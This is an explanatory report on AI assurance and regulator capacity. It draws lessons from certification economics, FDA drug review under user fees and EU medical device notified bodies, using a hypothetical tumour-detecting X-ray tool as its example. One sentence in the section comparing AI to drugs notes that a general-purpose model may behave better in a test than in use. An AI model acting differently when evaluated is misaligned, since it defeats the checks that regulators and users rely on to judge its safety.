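# Assurance of AI systems and the capacity of regulators: effects on trust and adoption

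## What assurance is, and why it might speed or slow adoption

Assurance means measuring and evaluating a system and communicating the evidence, so that people who did not build it have good grounds to believe it is safe and fit for purpose. The term comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), and has since spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. Medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors reach the public through an assurance regime, meaning the rules, standards, assessors and regulator that produce assurance in a sector. Many of these parts are new or missing for AI. People disagree about whether building them would speed or slow adoption (the actual use of a technology by firms, professionals or the public).

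### From requirement to regulator

Suppose a small company has built an AI tool that flags possible tumours on chest X-rays, and a hospital is considering buying it. The hospital cannot learn much by looking inside the model, so it needs evidence from elsewhere. In a mature sector, that evidence comes from a series of separate steps.

The chain starts with a requirement, which is a stated need. Here, the tool must not miss too many tumours. That is too vague to check until a standard, which is an agreed and published document, makes it measurable, for instance by setting a minimum share of tumours that the tool must find on X-rays it has never processed before. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advise writing standards about how a product performs, where possible, and leaving the design to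 the maker. They also warn that a standard may not cover everything that matters. Meeting a standard for a coffee pot's cord does not show that the heating element is safe. Similarly, a standard for X-rays of adults would be of little use to a children's hospital.

The test then produces data, which an assessor reviews to decide whether the tool meets the standard. This checking is called conformity assessment, whoever does it. Certification is an independent assessor's written statement that the tool meets the requirements. An accreditation body vouches for the assessor by formally recognising that it is competent and impartial. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, was piloting accreditation in 2025 for firms that certify AI management systems against the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. Such a certificate covers how a company organises its AI work, so it is only indirect evidence of how well any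 one of the company's tools finds tumours.

A regulator is a public body with legal powers that oversees assurance. It may do the checking with its own staff or delegate it to outside bodies, or even to the manufacturer's employees. EU law relies heavily on notified bodies, which are independent and usually private organisations that a member state designates to assess products before sale. A European manufacturer can also follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has referenced in its Official Journal. Products that meet the standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. In some industries, the manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

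The last link is surveillance, the repeated checking that keeps a certificate valid after the product is sold. For the X-ray tool, this could mean comparing its flags with later diagnoses, since a new scanner or a different mix of patients can make a tool less accurate even if it passed every earlier test.

### Who checks, and when

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, classifies checks by the interest of whoever performs them. A first-party check is done by the maker, or by an outside consultant whom the maker hires and controls. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a hospital using the system. A third-party check is done by a body that neither makes nor uses the system. Perhaps surprisingly, ISO/IEC list regulators among the second parties, because regulators act for consumers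 and the public.

A maker's own declaration is often enough. Carnahan and Phelps say it suits products whose failure would do little harm, or markets with adequate penalties and a way to remove bad products from sale. A missed tumour is a serious harm, so a hospital would probably want more than the maker's declaration.

Control can also come before harm (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Under pre-market approval, which is ex ante, the maker may not sell until a regulator has reviewed evidence and agreed. Ex post control works through lawsuits, fines and recalls. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors for choosing between safety rules and liability in court: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For the X-ray tool, these factors conflict. The company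 knows its model better than any official does, which favours liability. But a start-up could not compensate hundreds of patients, and a patient whose tumour went unflagged may never learn that software was involved, both of which favour safety rules. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that society generally does best to use both.

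### When buyers cannot see quality

The economic case for assurance goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can destroy a market. In its model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows the quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to an owner and three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse at every price, and no car is sold.

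A simpler version uses the X-ray tools and invented numbers. Half the tools on the market are good. Each is worth £100,000 a year to a hospital and costs its maker £70,000 a year to supply. The other half are bad, each worth £20,000 a year and costing £10,000. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £60,000, so the makers of good tools lose money and leave. Hospitals then realise that only bad tools remain, and the price drops to £20,000.

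Now add a certificate that costs a maker £300,000 a year, which is £10,000 per sale for a firm with thirty hospitals as customers.

| Situation | Most a hospital will pay | Good maker's cost per sale | Do good tools stay on the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | £60,000 | £70,000 | No |
| Only good tools can get the certificate | £100,000 | £80,000 | Yes |
| A third of the bad tools get it too | £80,000 | £80,000 | Barely |
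| All the bad tools get it too | £60,000 | £80,000 | No |
| Only good tools can get it, but the maker has ten customers | £100,000 | £100,000 | Barely |

So the certificate can still distinguish honest makers from others despite some errors. But if there are too many errors, it leaves honest makers worse off, because they pay the fee and still look no different from the rest.

Real certificates have failed in this way. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million websites, some with a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe. By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones do:

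P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe's seal did not meet this condition. Automated tests by the security firm SiteAdvisor classed 5.4% of certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of uncertified ones. Edelman blames lax checking, since TRUSTe relied on applicants' own assessments and collected its fees from the sites it certified. TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected the conclusion, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board Edelman sat, also marked sites down for things outside TRUSTe's rules, such as bundled spyware. Edelman responds that users seem to take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever its rules cover. That seems fair, and users may likewise read too much into AI certificates with a narrow scope.

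### Two predictions about adoption

One view is that assurance speeds adoption. The UK government argued in 2024 that organisations hold back from AI when they doubt that it will work or fear a public backlash, and that consumers who don't trust it will be cautious too. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also presents assurance as supporting adoption and growth. The government wants to expand AI use and build an assurance industry, and both documents assert the link more than they demonstrate it. Akerlof's argument does explain how assurance could speed adoption, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has modelled how a regulator's power to refuse drugs can give patients and doctors the confidence to use those it approves.

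The opposite view is that assurance adds cost and delay, which fall hardest on newcomers. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for secure IT products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost. Much of this cost is fixed. In the last row of the table, the certificate is accurate, but the maker with ten customers pays £30,000 per sale and has no profit left, while a company with three hundred would pay £1,000 per sale. Akerlof also remarked that institutions that arise to deal with hidden quality can concentrate power, with ill effects of their own.

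Whether assurance protects incumbents depends a good deal on the price of a certificate and the wait for one. Guarantees and brand names also reassure buyers, as Akerlof pointed out, and established companies already have well-known brands, which start-ups lack. A credible certificate that a start-up can afford may therefore be worth more to it than to its larger rivals.

Both predictions concern trust, which is an attitude of the buyer. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool and its maker, so a buyer can trust a tool that doesn't deserve it or mistrust one that does. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an example of each error. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed children to measles. She argues that audit is valuable when it gives outsiders evidence they can use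 to tell who is trustworthy, but that much of it does not. She also observes that public trust fell in the polls over two or three decades of heavier accountability. That is only a correlation, and she allows that real malpractice explains part of it, but it is a reason not to assume that more checking always increases trust.

The UK government calls its aim "justified trust", so adoption figures alone can't show whether assurance is working. A regime that drives bad X-ray tools off the market may reduce total sales while leaving patients better off. If hospitals rush to buy tools with a worthless seal, both adoption and harm increase.

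### Why AI is hard to assure

An engineer can check ordinary software against a written specification of what it should do. The X-ray tool learns to recognise tumours from thousands of labelled images, and nobody writes down the rule it uses. An assessor therefore has to test the tool on a sample of cases, and the results hold only for similar cases. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute of what AI regulation can learn from medicines, finance and climate policy, cautions that good results in one setting may reveal little about another. It adds that a system's behaviour can change with new data, and argues for monitoring after sale for both reasons.

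Developers also update their models, sometimes every few weeks, whereas a certificate describes the version the assessor tested. The X-ray tool has one task, but a general-purpose model may both draft contracts and answer medical questions, and no one can list in advance every requirement it ought to meet.

The institutions that support AI assurance are also immature. The 2024 guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and many AI standards are still in draft or little used. CDEI, a British government unit, interviewed experts in fields from aerospace to bioethics for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a regime to mature. Assessors may need a developer's training data or access to the model's inner workings, which developers often refuse on grounds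 of confidentiality. In June 2026 the trade body techUK reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that British AI assessors still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

### Strictness, clarity and capacity

People who complain that regulation slows AI, and those who reply that it builds confidence, often confuse strictness, clarity and regulatory capacity. Strictness is how much the rules demand, such as how many tumours a diagnostic tool must find and how much proof its maker must supply. Clarity is how well a maker can predict what will satisfy the assessor. Regulatory capacity is the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and access to information that let a regulator or its appointed assessors do their work.

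A vague standard or a long wait for assessment can keep a good tool off the market on its own. For example, a maker with thirty customers might stand to earn £900,000 a year before paying £300,000 for its certificate. If the standard is so vague that the maker puts its chance of passing at one in four, it would expect to lose money by applying, even if the tool would in fact have passed. If the standard is clear but the assessor has a six-month queue, the maker loses £450,000 in earnings while it waits, which is more than the certificate costs. Both problems can be addressed without lowering safety requirements.

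Separating these effects requires cases in which one changes while the others stay the same. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes such a case, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and rechecked a fifth of their readings. In the second year, they also tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and pollution fell as well. The legal limit had not changed, so the gain came from better checking. Because the changes to auditing were tested together, the experiment cannot show which mattered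 most.

Evidence on adoption would similarly need to separate the effects of capacity, clarity and strictness. If limited capacity is the main obstacle, adding reviewers under unchanged rules should shorten waits and bring products into use sooner, with no rise in later recalls. If unclear rules are the problem, new guidance that leaves the safety standard unchanged should reduce failed applications, narrow disagreements between assessors and draw in firms that had stayed away. If strictness slows adoption, some makers should withdraw when the standard rises, even if queues stay short and guidance stays good. It would then matter whether their tools were bad, or were good but the makers could not afford to prove it.

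A new law usually makes the standard stricter, the rules less clear and the assessors busier at the same time, so the effects of each are hard to separate. Edelman's study includes a small example. BBBOnline, a competitor of TRUSTe, vetted its applicants more strictly, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, too few for a statistically firm comparison. But it had a backlog of applicants and had issued just 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to newcomers. Edelman suspected that too few sites had signed up. Outsiders cannot tell how many sites stayed away because of the strict test and how many because of the queue.

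## Medicines: approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and the effect of more reviewers

American drug regulation offers a better chance to separate the effects of strict standards from those of slow review. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may be sold, charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. The FDA's capacity grew considerably as a result, but its standards stayed the same, at least on paper. Companies still had to show that their drugs were safe and that they worked.

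### From the laboratory to the label

A company tests a new compound on animals, then on people in three phases. Phase I tests for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II gives preliminary evidence that the drug helps patients, and phase III checks that evidence in trials large enough to be statistically convincing. The economist Mary Olson reports in *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (2009) that human trials typically involve 600 to 3,000 people and take two to ten years. The company then submits its data to the FDA for pre-market approval, and reviewers may approve the drug, refuse it or list faults the company must correct before approval.

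An approved drug comes with a label where doctors can find its uses and risks. The most serious risks go in a "black box" warning. In 1998, for example, the FDA took less than five months to approve Herceptin, an important advance against some breast cancers. Because the drug also raises the risk of heart failure, its label carried a black box warning from the start.

Trials miss rare harms. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing even once in a trial of 3,000 people. The FDA therefore collects reports of adverse reactions after a drug goes on sale, and it can demand further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market. But follow-up is a weak point. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their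 85 commitments to do further studies.

### Fees, reviewers and deadlines

In the 1980s the FDA took about two and a half years to review and approve a typical new drug. Many medicines reached British patients well before they reached Americans, and AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies all pressed for faster decisions. This pressure led to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, which set a fee of $100,000 for a full application in its first year, rising to $573,500 by 2004, with waivers for small firms. The FDA's drug centre spent most of the money on hiring, and grew from 1,408 staff in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000.

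In return, the agency promised to act on 90% of applications within six months for drugs that appeared to offer a real therapeutic advance, and within twelve months (later ten) for the rest. The fees would lapse after five years unless Congress renewed them, so the agency risked losing the money if it missed its deadlines.

The FDA can act on an application by sending it back with questions, so meeting a deadline does not necessarily mean approving the drug. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, therefore measured the whole time from application to approval for 662 drugs. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the Act, and at that rate the average would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 months in 2002. It actually fell to 14.2 months. By this estimate, the Act accounts for about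 6 of the 10 months saved, or 62%, and most of the gain came in its first five years.

Reviews could have become faster because of the extra reviewers or because of the deadlines. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff. The amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more than its source. At that rate, the 372 people who joined the drug centre between 1992 and 2000 would have shortened reviews by about twelve months, which is more than the entire fall that Berndt and colleagues measured. An ordinary increase in the agency's budget might therefore have worked as well as industry fees.

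Olson (2002) disagrees. Congress had raised the FDA's budget several times before 1992 with little effect on speed, and in those years a larger staff was associated with longer reviews. That relationship reversed only after the Act. In her comparison of annual averages from 1971 to 1998, which allowed for budget, staff and the number of applications, the reform was associated with reviews 34% to 35% shorter. She credits the Act's incentives. A 1962 law had already set a limit of 180 days, but the agency seldom met it and faced few consequences for missing it.

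These results conflict less than they appear to. Berndt and colleagues did not include staff numbers in their analysis, so their estimate of the Act's effect includes the effect of the staff it paid for. Olson tried to separate the two, but she had only six years of data from after the reform, and the FDA had both the fees and the deadlines throughout. The agency probably needed the extra reviewers to work faster, and the deadlines probably ensured that it used them for that purpose.

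The FDA's strictness may also have changed slightly. It eventually approved about 66% of applications before the Act and roughly 80% of those submitted between 1993 and 1995. Reviewers might have become more lenient, or companies that now had to pay might have held back weak applications. The first five years under the Act are a better test of the effect of reviewer capacity than later years, because the 1997 renewal also changed the rules. It allowed approval on a single well-controlled trial in some cases, which lowered the burden of proof, and set timetables for answering companies' questions about trial design, which made the rules clearer.

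Faster reviews brought drugs to American patients sooner. Companies chose the United States for the first launch of 44 new drugs between 1982 and 1992, and of 156 between 1993 and 2003, while first launches in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Olson estimates that shorter reviews alone made a first launch in the US 14% more likely. She had found in earlier work that larger and more experienced companies got quicker reviews before the Act but lost this advantage in the three years after it. This suggests that a regulator with too few staff can be a barrier to small and new firms even when its rules treat all firms alike.

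### Did speed cost lives?

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, tried to weigh the benefits of faster approval against the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn. They estimated how much later each of 284 drugs would have reached the market without the Act, and used the drugs' sales to value the earlier arrival at $18 billion to $31 billion for companies and patients together. At $100,000 per life-year, that equals 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Even assuming that the Act was to blame for every new drug withdrawn after 1992 and that none of these drugs had done any good, they put the loss at about 56,000 life-years.

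The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the gains in life-years were converted from sums of money, not counted from survivors. If a life-year is valued at $300,000, the highest value Philipson and colleagues consider, the gains shrink to between 60,000 and about 103,000 life-years, and the lower figure barely exceeds the harm. Their upper bound on the harm also covers only drugs that left the market, so it omits any extra injuries from drugs that stayed on sale.

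Olson looked for such injuries in a 2008 study of 310 drugs. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reported deaths in a drug's first two years, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang studied 293 drugs over much the same period and found no reliable link between review time and reported harm after accounting for each drug's novelty and how long it had already been used in other countries. Both studies rely on voluntary reports, which doctors may file more readily for a drug that is new to them.

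Grabowski and Wang did find that a drug launched first in the United States had about 20 more reports of serious harm a year than one that patients abroad had already taken for twelve months. American reviewers used to learn from foreign patients' experience, and faster approval left them with less of it to draw on. Speed can therefore add to risk even if reviewers are as careful as before.

Review deadlines may make approved drugs less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter conceded some mistakes but said the agency's records also had errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still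 finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved just before a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few cases make a large difference. Haste may not be the cause, because reviewers may take until the deadline over the drugs that worry them most.

The FDA's head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that Carpenter thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on a large increase in staff. The safety evidence is too mixed to show that he was right, but the evidence against the Act concerns rushed reviews. None of these studies found that hiring more reviewers made drugs more dangerous.

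### An agency that its industry pays for

Fees raise an old worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. TRUSTe and the Gujarat auditors both took money from the firms they checked, and both passed firms they should have failed. The FDA differs because a drug company pays when it applies, whatever the outcome, and cannot take its application to a more lenient agency if it wants to sell in the United States.

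The industry is more likely to influence the agency when the fees are renewed every five years, since the two then negotiate the agency's performance goals. Olson concedes that the features that made the FDA faster also create a conflict of interest. The fees also affected which work the agency did. At first, the law let it spend them only on reviewing new drugs, not on monitoring drugs' safety after sale. Industry lobbyists opposed changing this, arguing that taxpayers should fund safety monitoring because it protects public health. Olson answers that reviewing new drugs protects public health just as much.

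The FDA has come to depend more on fees, which covered 47% of the cost of reviewing drugs in 2002 and about 70% by 2025, according to *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF. The government cut 3,500 FDA posts in 2025, nearly a fifth of the workforce. It said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but ITIF still expects disruption to reviews and safety monitoring. Congress wanted fees to add to public money, not replace it, so the law requires the FDA to return them if its public funding falls below a 1997 threshold, adjusted for inflation.

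### The drugs that never arrived

Under the law of 1962, which followed the thalidomide disaster, companies now had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, where before they had only to prove it was safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this change had done patients more harm than good. He used data from the years before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and concluded that it had cut the number by more than half. He estimated that patients lost far more from the good drugs they never got than they saved by avoiding useless ones.

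Peltzman and later writers also explained why a regulator might be too cautious. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that a treatment existed. Chorniy and Bailey found a pattern that fits this argument among drugs approved between 1999 and 2005. In categories where reviews took three months longer, companies had one fewer drug in development on average, although slow categories may also be medically harder.

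Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that Britain had a smaller decline too. Events after 1992 also suggest that at least part of the American delay came from the queue and the agency's incentives, and that Congress could reduce it without repealing the requirement to prove that a drug worked. In the early 1980s companies launched only 2% to 3% of new drugs in the United States first, but by 1998 the figure was over 60%, with the requirement still in force. This evidence does not address Peltzman's point about drugs that companies never developed because the trials cost too much.

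### How a veto could increase use

Another reply is that Peltzman left out the confidence that approval can give patients and doctors. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) built a mathematical model of this effect in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*. In their model, even the company is unsure how good its drug is and can learn more only from a trial, whereas the seller in Akerlof's market knows the quality of the goods.

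Suppose that a drug's quality is the share of patients it helps. The company's knowledge so far is equivalent to having seen 2 successes in 6 patients, so its best estimate is 2/6, or 0.333. In the model this is a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a proportion. With *m* successes in *n* trials, it has

mean = *m*/*n* and variance = *m*(*n* − *m*) / (*n*²(*n* + 1))

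Without a regulator, the company would start selling the drug at once, because it profits from any drug it can sell and a trial would cost money without making the drug any better. If a regulator approves only drugs with an estimate above 0.35, the company has to run a trial, and each new patient changes the estimate.

| Evidence from new trials | Estimated quality | Does it pass 0.35? |
|---|---|---|
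| None | 2/6 = 0.333 | No |
| One success | 3/7 = 0.429 | Yes |
| One failure | 2/7 = 0.286 | No |
| One failure, then one success | 3/8 = 0.375 | Yes |
| Two failures | 2/8 = 0.250 | No |

If the first trial succeeds, the company applies for approval. If it fails, the company runs a second trial if that is cheap enough, and gives up if that fails too. The first trial leaves the estimate at 0.333 on average, with a one-third chance of raising it to 0.429 and a two-thirds chance of lowering it to 0.286, but it reduces the average variance from about 0.032 to 0.027. The company and the regulator disagree only about how good a drug has to be, but their disagreement leads the company to produce information that neither would have paid for out of curiosity.

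This example assumes that the regulator knows as much as the company. In the full model, the company knows more, and firms with weaker drugs also apply. The regulator cannot always distinguish weaker drugs from stronger ones, and it rejects some applications at random. As a result, the average quality of submitted drugs is usually exactly at the threshold. The veto may therefore raise quality only slightly, and the model's main result holds even if the veto does not raise quality.

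The second half of the model concerns a doctor who prescribes one drug at a time and learns from the results. Her estimate of a drug combines what she believed at the start with what she has seen since:

estimate = (*b*/*v* + *X*/*s*²) / (1/*v* + *t*/*s*²)

Here *b* is her starting estimate and *v* its variance, *X* is the total benefit she has observed over time *t*, and *s*² measures how noisy her observations are. When trials have made *v* small, she can rely on the starting estimate before she has treated anyone. She therefore switches sooner from a mediocre drug to a better one that has been approved, even if an untested rival has a slightly higher reputation. She also switches sooner to a cheaper drug of equal quality. More people use the good products, although nobody in the model dislikes risk for its own sake.

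The result depends on the model's penalty for abandoning a product. Without that penalty, an uncertain drug might be more attractive, because a doctor could keep using it if it turned out well and lose little by dropping it if it didn't. The penalty seems reasonable for medicines, since a patient can lose months to a failed treatment.

Carpenter and colleagues list several limits. Their model does not count all the costs of approval, so it cannot show that a system like the FDA's is worth having. It also leaves out sudden disasters and assumes that trial results reach users, which they often do not. The confidence effect disappears if people think the regulator is incompetent or colluding with the company, so capture could reduce the use of good drugs as well as let in bad ones.

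There is little direct evidence. Carpenter and colleagues cite the economist Marc Law, who found that Americans ate more of the foods that state laws regulated, but those laws did not require approval before sale. Around 1970, the FDA removed drugs that were safe but had no proof of working, and Carpenter and colleagues also planned to study whether doctors then prescribed the remaining drugs with more confidence. That would be a closer test, because the removals concerned proof that the drugs worked and had little to do with safety.

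### What AI has in common with a drug

A tool that finds tumours on X-rays is fairly similar to a medicine because it has one use, hospitals can count its mistakes, and the FDA already clears such software as a medical device. General-purpose models are harder to regulate this way. Carpenter and Ezell ask what drug approval relies on and which of those conditions hold for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

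Some of the conditions that have helped drug regulation also apply to large AI models. Training one takes so much money and computing power that few companies can attempt it, and drug regulation has likewise benefited from having a manageable number of firms to watch. A regulator could also detect large training runs through the data centres that host them.

The main difficulty in applying drug-style approval to AI is that the products differ. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. Developers and customers keep altering AI models, and it is unclear how much change makes a model a new product that needs a new approval. Toxicologists have also spent decades learning how drugs damage the liver, whereas a general-purpose model may do harm in ways that nobody has thought to look for, and it may behave better in a test than in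 use. A drug that fails its trials does no further harm if it is never sold, but thieves could copy a model before its release, so blocking its sale might come too late.

AI developers also lack drug companies' main reason to cooperate with the regulator. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that a pharmaceutical firm earns nothing until the regulator approves its product, while large technology companies can budget for fines as a cost of doing business. In the model of Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, companies run trials because the regulator can keep their products off the market. A regulator that could only fine AI companies after release might have little evidence to review, even with excellent reviewers.

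## Medical devices in the European Union: stricter rules with too few assessors

In 1992 Congress gave the FDA more reviewers and left its standards largely unchanged. The European Union did nearly the reverse for medical devices. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required more evidence from manufacturers and made notified bodies, the EU's independent assessors, requalify before issuing certificates under it. By the end of 2020, five months before the law took effect, only 18 had requalified, according to their trade association, Team-NB (2026).

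### How notified bodies work

Under European law, medical devices range from sticking plasters to pacemakers and include some software. The law sorts them into risk classes. The makers of most low-risk devices declare for themselves that their products comply. Riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body.

In the EU, organisations called notified bodies certify medical devices, and no European agency approves them as the FDA does in the United States. A national authority designates the notified bodies in its own country after assessing them jointly with experts from the European Commission and other member states. Each designation covers particular kinds of device, so a body authorised to assess X-ray software may not be authorised to assess heart valves. The manufacturer chooses a body designated for its kind of device, signs a contract and pays the body's fees. The resulting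 certificate is valid throughout the EU.

The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, which covers how the company designs, makes and monitors its products. It also reviews the technical file, which contains the design, the risk analysis and the clinical evidence. Each high-risk device needs its own product certificate, while for medium-risk devices the body certifies the quality system and checks a sample of files. Certificates last up to five years, during which the body must return at least once a year. It must also arrive unannounced at least once every five years.

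Like the industrial plants in Gujarat, manufacturers choose and pay their own assessors. The main safeguard is that the national authority supervises the notified body and can withdraw its designation.

### The PIP scandal and the new law

The EU's directives from the 1990s used the same basic system with looser requirements. Under them, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For several years PIP filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone that TÜV Rheinland had approved. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) reports that thousands of women were harmed.

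An assessor that reads files and announces its visits is unlikely to catch a maker that lies about its ingredients. In a German patient's case against TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the directives gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a maker's business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply.

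The women received a different implant from the one PIP had described, so better clinical trials would not have stopped PIP. But the European Commission also cites problems with certain metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes. It concluded from these cases that makers had collected too little clinical data on some devices and that authorities had supervised notified bodies too loosely. The rules for designating and monitoring these bodies were so imprecise that patient protection varied between countries.

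The 2017 Regulation required more clinical evidence, moved some devices into higher risk classes, and set tougher conditions for notified bodies. The tougher conditions may make certificates more reliable, but they also mean that fewer bodies can issue them, at least at first.

### Applications and certificates

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) includes a regular survey of notified bodies that the Commission pays for. The table gives running totals from that survey and Team-NB's count of designated bodies. It leaves out laboratory tests, which have a separate regulation.

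| Date | Bodies designated by the end of the previous year | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 18 | 1,840 | 224 |
| April 2022 | 25 | 6,188 | 1,069 |
| March 2023 | 36 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 42 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 50 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

Between March 2023 and February 2024, manufacturers filed about 9,600 applications and notified bodies issued about 4,000 certificates. In the year to February 2026, certificates outnumbered applications, by about 5,800 to 4,400.

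The true length of the queue is unknown. Applications exceed certificates by 14,888, but the two totals count different things. One application can lead to several certificates, and only about 9,700 of the certificates were first-time ones. The application total also includes applications that manufacturers withdrew or that notified bodies refused (989 by February 2026), and 9,724 requests to change existing certificates. Some bodies have also changed how they count, and the running total of applications even fell slightly between June 2025 and February 2026.

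About 65% of applications led to a signed contract within two months, but the assessment itself takes much longer. Of the 39 assessment bodies that had certified both a quality system and a product, 51% said in February 2026 that certifying both took 13 to 18 months on average, and 41% said it took longer.

Manufacturers report longer waits than notified bodies do. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of companies, with data to October 2025, 54% of those that gave a figure said certification took at least 19 months, compared with 36% of notified bodies at the same date. Companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, and the notified bodies' percentage counts each body equally, however many certificates it has issued. Many of the bodies' figures are also likely to be rough, since the institute found that only 17 of 53 had a system that could provide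 data on certification times.

### An illustration of delay near full load

A simple model with invented numbers shows why waits can grow so quickly. One assessment team takes files in order of arrival. Each file needs a month of work on average, but some need far more than others, and files arrive at random. If *s* is the average work per file and *ρ* is the share of the time that the team is busy, queueing theory gives

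average time from arrival to decision = *s* / (1 − *ρ*)

| Share of time the team is busy | Average months to a decision | Months of that spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 95% | 20 | 19 |

Increasing the share of time the team is busy from 50% to 80% adds three months to the wait, while increasing it from 90% to 95% adds ten. The team cannot save idle hours for later, so it needs quiet weeks to catch up after a busy month. A team that is busy 95% of the time has very few. At 100%, the queue would keep growing.

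If a new law adds a fifth to the work on every file, a team that was busy 80% of the time becomes busy 96% of the time, and the average time to a decision rises from 5 months to 30. If the team hired enough people to work a fifth faster, the average would return to 5 months with the new law still in force. Either keeping the old law or hiring more staff would have prevented the delay, so there is no sensible way to say how much of it was caused by the new law and how much by the shortage of staff.

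Real notified bodies have many teams, which can shorten waits by sharing work, although specialisation limits how much they can share. Team-NB says a new assessor needs 12 to 18 months of training, so a body that starts hiring when a queue appears gets little help from new staff for a year or more.

### Devices that left the market

The consultancy EY studied the effects on supply for the Commission in 2023 and 2024 and received 470 survey responses. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026) that 57% of respondents said they had cut their range of devices because of the new regulations. It also reports that 17% of companies had stopped making devices entirely, but quotes a passage from the study saying that 24% had stopped production for the EU market. These may be different measures,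 since a firm can leave the EU market and keep selling elsewhere.

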